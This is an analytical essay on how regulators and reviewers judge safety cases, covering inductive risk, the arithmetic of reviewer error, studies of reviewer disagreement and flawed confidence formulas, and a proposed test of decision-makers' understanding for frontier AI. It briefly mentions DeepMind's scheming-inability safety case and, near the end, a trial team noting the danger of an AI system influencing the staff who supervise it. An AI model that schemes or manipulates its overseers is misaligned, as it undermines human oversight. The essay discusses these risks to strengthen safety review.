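The amount of evidence an official should demand depends partly on what happens if the claim is false. Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that the same is true for scientists. No evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist has to decide whether the evidence is strong enough to accept it, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. Philosophers call the risk of such a mistake inductive risk. Rudner argued that people should want much stronger evidence that a drug does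 not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is not defective.

A simple calculation shows the effect. Let p be the probability that a safety case is true, L the harm of accepting it if it is false, and B the harm of rejecting it if it is true. Accepting has an expected harm of (1 − p)L and rejecting has an expected harm of pB, so accepting is better when

p > L / (L + B)

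If wrongly accepting a safety case would do 9 times as much harm as wrongly rejecting it, a regulator needs to be more than 90% sure that the case is true before accepting it, and more than 99% sure if it would do 99 times as much harm. Two regulators who weigh these harms differently can therefore read the same evidence, agree that the case is 95% likely to be true, and reasonably make opposite decisions.

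Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject it, and let others decide what to do. He pointed out that a scientist often can't know how people will use a result. A batch of polio vaccine might go to children or to animals, and the two uses call for different degrees of certainty, but a single announcement that the batch is safe has to serve for both.

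Jeffrey's proposal suits safety cases in one respect, because a company that wants to use an AI model may tolerate far less harm than the developer assumed. But Rudner had anticipated the proposal, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 95% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 95%, and must have decided that the evidence for this was good enough. Jeffrey denied that having a degree of belief means accepting a further hypothesis about it.

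Heather Douglas raises a more practical objection in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). Scientists make many uncertain choices before they have any probability to report. Between 1978 and 1990, for example, three evaluations of the same rat liver slides from a study of dioxin, a toxic chemical, produced different cancer counts. Anyone who classifies a borderline slide risks understating the danger by calling it harmless or overstating the danger by calling it cancerous. The testers of the chemistry tutor would face the same kind of choice if the model completed most of a practice task but left out one step. An official who saw only the score of 6 out of 200 would not know how they had made that choice.

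In *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), Douglas argues that values can justify demanding more evidence when a mistake would be harmful, but that wanting a conclusion to be true is never evidence for it. By this standard, Boeing's managers could legitimately consider the cost of delay when they decided how much testing was enough, but not when they judged whether pilots would respond to MCAS in time.

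Jeffrey's view is still an attractive aim. Reviewers could state how likely they think the top claim is to be true and describe the borderline choices behind that estimate. Few do this, and CERN's physicists deliberately avoided it.

### What a reviewer's acceptance adds

Suppose 90% of the safety cases developers submit are true, and a reviewer accepts 95% of the true ones and 50% of the false ones. Out of 1,000 cases, the reviewer accepts 855 of the 900 true ones and 50 of the 100 false ones. About 94.5% of the accepted cases (855 of 905) are true, so acceptance raises the probability that a case is true by only about 4.5 percentage points.

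| | True cases | False cases | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| Accepted by one reviewer | 855 | 50 | 94.5% |
| Also accepted by a second reviewer with independent errors | 812 | 25 | 97% |
| Also accepted by a second reviewer who makes the same errors | 855 | 50 | 94.5% |

Two reviewers are independent here if the first's mistakes don't make the second more likely to make them too. Real reviewers probably fall between full independence and always making the same mistakes. If the second accepted 80% of the false cases that the first had accepted, the probability that a case accepted by both is true would rise to only 95.3%.

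In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), Goldman describes an extreme case: if a guru's followers believe whatever the guru says, someone who already knows the guru's opinion learns nothing from hearing theirs. The committees that endorsed CERN's safety report used some judgment of their own, but they relied heavily on the same calculation, so their endorsements were weaker evidence than the same number of separate analyses would have been.

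This reviewer's rejections are more informative than their acceptances. Of the 95 rejected cases, 50 are false, so a rejection lowers the probability that a case is true from 90% to about 47%. Someone who started out 90% sure of every case would average 0.82 on Goldman's measure, and about 0.86 after taking the verdicts into account. The review therefore has some value by that standard, even though the reviewer accepts half of the false cases.

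If a stricter reviewer accepted only 5% of false cases, their acceptance would raise the probability that a case is true to 99.4%. It would take four of the original reviewers, with independent errors, to get above 99%. A regulator that must be 99% sure may therefore do better to give one reviewer more time and access than to add more reviewers.

The result also depends on what share of the cases developers submit are true. If only half were, a case accepted by the original reviewer would have just a 66% probability of being true. Nobody knows the real share for frontier AI. Review might raise it, because a developer that expects a strict reviewer has a reason to fix a weak case or not submit it. A count of the reviewer's verdicts would not show that benefit.

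### Whether reviewers can tell good arguments from bad

Researchers do not seem to have measured either of the reviewer's two rates on real safety cases. Doing so would require a large set of cases known to be true or false. The available studies instead examine whether reviewers find the same faults, whether their estimates are accurate and whether calculation can improve on their judgement.

*A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, 2006) reports a small test on three published safety cases. Two members of the team read each argument separately, marked any faulty reasoning and then agreed on a final list. They found 29 fallacies in the case for letting aircraft over Europe fly with less vertical distance between them, 2 in the case for a proposed radioactive waste store in Switzerland, and 14 in a preliminary case for the whole of Europe's airspace.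 In the first case, for example, four statements were meant to support the claim that the design of pilots' training was valid, but three of them established only that somebody had specified parts of the training.

Only 8 of these 45 fallacies were marked by both reviewers. Some of the difference is trivial, because one reviewer stopped marking a mistake that kept recurring in the first argument while the other marked it every time. But the two reviewers also found 13 fallacies of other types in that argument and had none of them in common. Even when both complained about ambiguous language, they pointed to different passages.

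This disagreement suggests that a single reviewer misses many fallacies and that a second would catch some of them. We can also roughly estimate how many both missed, using a method biologists use to count fish. In the third argument, one reviewer marked 10 fallacies, the other marked 8, and 4 were the same. The second reviewer therefore found 40% of the fallacies the first had found. If the second reviewer also found 40% of all the fallacies in the argument, there were about 20, and the two reviewers missed about 6. This estimate relies on very small numbers and assumes that all fallacies were equally easy to spot, which is unlikely.

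Greenwell and colleagues judged the form of the arguments and did not assess whether the systems were safe. The European airspace plan could have been safe even though the argument for it contained 29 fallacies. Similarly, METR could agree with Anthropic's conclusion without accepting its argument.

A more recent data set shows similar disagreement about objections to safety cases. Two safety experts rated 171 objections that an AI model had written to two real cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the system that protects the LHC's equipment. They scored each objection from 0 to 2 on how well it identified what was wrong, where the problem lay and why it mattered. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) reports the experts' agreement using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.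 The values ranged from −0.02 to 0.44. At the low end, the experts gave the same score to 42 of 75 objections, or 56%, when chance alone would have produced about 57%.

The measure penalizes disagreement heavily when most scores are the same, as they were here, because chance agreement is then high. Still, the experts often disagreed about whether an objection was specific or generic. Rohlinger and colleagues trained software to predict the ratings, with some success, but predicting the experts' ratings can't show that the experts were right.

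Reviewers also have to find the argument before they can judge it. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) describes people searching through hundreds of pages to work out what a safety case claims, and compares this to archaeology. The effort can lead reviewers to comment mainly on the presentation.

### Replacing judgement with a number

Some engineers hope to make reviews more consistent by calculating how much confidence an argument deserves. The reviewer typically scores each piece of evidence, and a formula combines the scores into a figure for the top claim. Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined 12 such techniques in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. They tried to reproduce the inventors' examples, then changed the inputs to see whether the results remained believable. They found implausible results for nine techniques. They had no worked example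 to reproduce for two of the others, and the example for the third was unsuitable for this test.

One technique for calculating confidence gave a system with 21 hazards a score of 0.77 for the claim that it was safe, even though the evidence about one hazard was almost worthless. When Graydon and Holloway counted 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or the evidence, the score fell to 0.08. They tested another technique by lowering the reviewer's confidence that the hazard analysis was complete from 99.9% to 0.1%. Confidence in the system's safety fell only from 90% to 86%, which is far too high for a reviewer who is almost certain that the analysis missed hazards.

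The inventors had tested only two of the 12 techniques on people, and neither test shows that a regulator could rely on the figures. In one experiment, 31 master's students rated short arguments on a five-point scale. Their ratings typically differed from the technique's by between 0.66 and 1.10 points, about as much as the students' own ratings changed when they repeated the task. But the researchers had used the same ratings to set up the technique, and a match with students' opinions doesn't show that either was correct. In the other test, 21 safety experts were surveyed after watching a presentation; 13 agreed that the technique would make assessments more accurate, and eight were neutral.

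### Expert estimates of rare accidents

The experts' own estimates of risk have a similar problem. In *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, Rae and Alexander (2017) combined existing research from several fields and found no good evidence that experts estimate the risk of major accidents more accurately than other people. An earlier review covered eight studies that compared experts with the public, but none measured whose estimates were closer to the truth. In one experiment, insurance underwriters did only slightly better than the public at judging causes of death, although they regularly worked with such data.

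People get better at prediction by finding out whether they were right, but nobody who estimates the chance of a very rare accident gets that feedback. Experts also tend to be overconfident, giving narrower ranges than other people without being more accurate. Rae and Alexander think experts plausibly have an advantage when they understand the mechanism, as when an engineer calculates whether a beam will hold a load. A reviewer's opinion that a particular valve will close is therefore better evidence than their opinion that the whole plant has a one in a million chance of exploding.

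Averaging several estimates usually helps because errors in opposite directions offset each other, but it does not remove a bias that the estimates share. If the true value is 250 and two experts guess 200 and 290, they are wrong by 50 and 40, but their average of 245 is wrong by only 5. If they guess 200 and 230, their average is wrong by 35, which is no better than picking one of the two guesses at random would be on average.

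Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, compared experts' forecasts with what later happened. He found that a few errors were so large that averages might stabilize slowly as more experts were added, and that the experts' success was modestly correlated, so they were not fully independent. This supports the advice in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* that reviewers should first read a case alone to avoid groupthink, though reading alone can't remove a bias they all acquired in the same training.

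### Testing whether decision-makers understand a case

A good safety case used to show at least that its writers understood the system, because they could hardly have written it otherwise. AI has weakened that inference. Bloomfield (2026) warns in *Understanding* that AI-written documents can look coherent even when no person understands them. Pressure to release products quickly makes this worse, because people have less time to examine what they sign.

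Graydon and Lehman (2025), in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, surveyed 14 works on using AI to write or criticise assurance arguments. Eight included a study of how well this worked, but none showed that it would work on a full safety case. The models in those studies were far weaker than today's, so the survey is a poor guide to what AI can do now. Graydon and Lehman also pointed out that supervising a machine's argument is a different task from writing one, and that nobody knew how well people do it. Improvements in the models don't show how well people can supervise them, and more fluent arguments might make supervision harder.

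In August 2026, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, proposed testing the person who makes the decision. The decision-maker would write a short argument, called a Personal Understanding Statement, for the claim that they understand enough to decide. It would cover four subjects:

- the safety argument and its evidence
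- the system and its surroundings
- the decision and what would follow from a mistake
- the reasons for considering this decision and not an alternative

For each, the decision-maker would have to show that they can trace the reasoning, explain it in their own words, predict what would change if some evidence proved weaker, raise objections, and say how the case might need revision. Suggested tests include defending the case without help from AI and responding to a plausible AI-written argument that contains a logical flaw. The decision-maker would also list what they do not understand and say whether the decision depends on it. They could rely on someone else's understanding, but would have to justify that trust.

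A team of four tried out the method for 12 weeks, with support from a research leader and from Bloomfield, who had designed it. They played experts and decision-makers at RobotCorp, an imaginary company that makes robots to work alongside people and wants to use Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software. The team hoped to reuse Google DeepMind's scheming case but found that it did not fit, because its claim assumed Google's internal oversight, which customers do not get with the model. The case also covered only severe harm, far above RobotCorp's limit of $10 million in losses.

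The exercise changed the team's decision from whether to start using the model to whether to invest in better controls and gather more evidence. When they compared their argument with official guidance on disloyal employees, they noticed dangers they had left out, such as an AI system influencing the staff who supervise it. Writing the statements also made members admit that they did not understand parts of a case they had helped to write. They separately sketched how the method would apply to the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about superintelligent AI.

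Barrett and colleagues devised the tests of understanding but never gave them to anyone. In the trial, a small team was able to follow most of the method and found it useful, but there was no real decision-maker or comparison group, and much of the evidence the case would have needed did not exist. It is unknown whether the tests can distinguish people who understand a case from people who have memorised a summary, or whether those who pass make better decisions.

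A test of understanding could catch some failures that the usual paperwork missed. QinetiQ's representative could not have explained the Nimrod's safety case, because nobody at the company had read the reports. But Lord Kelvin understood his argument about the age of the Earth, so the test would not have revealed the physics it was missing.

In a large organisation, a chief executive may rely on a technology chief, who relies on a head of research, who relies on the safety engineers. Barrett and colleagues leave open what would justify the trust at each step. If they all rely on one engineer's reading of the evidence, their signatures don't make it more likely that the engineer is right.
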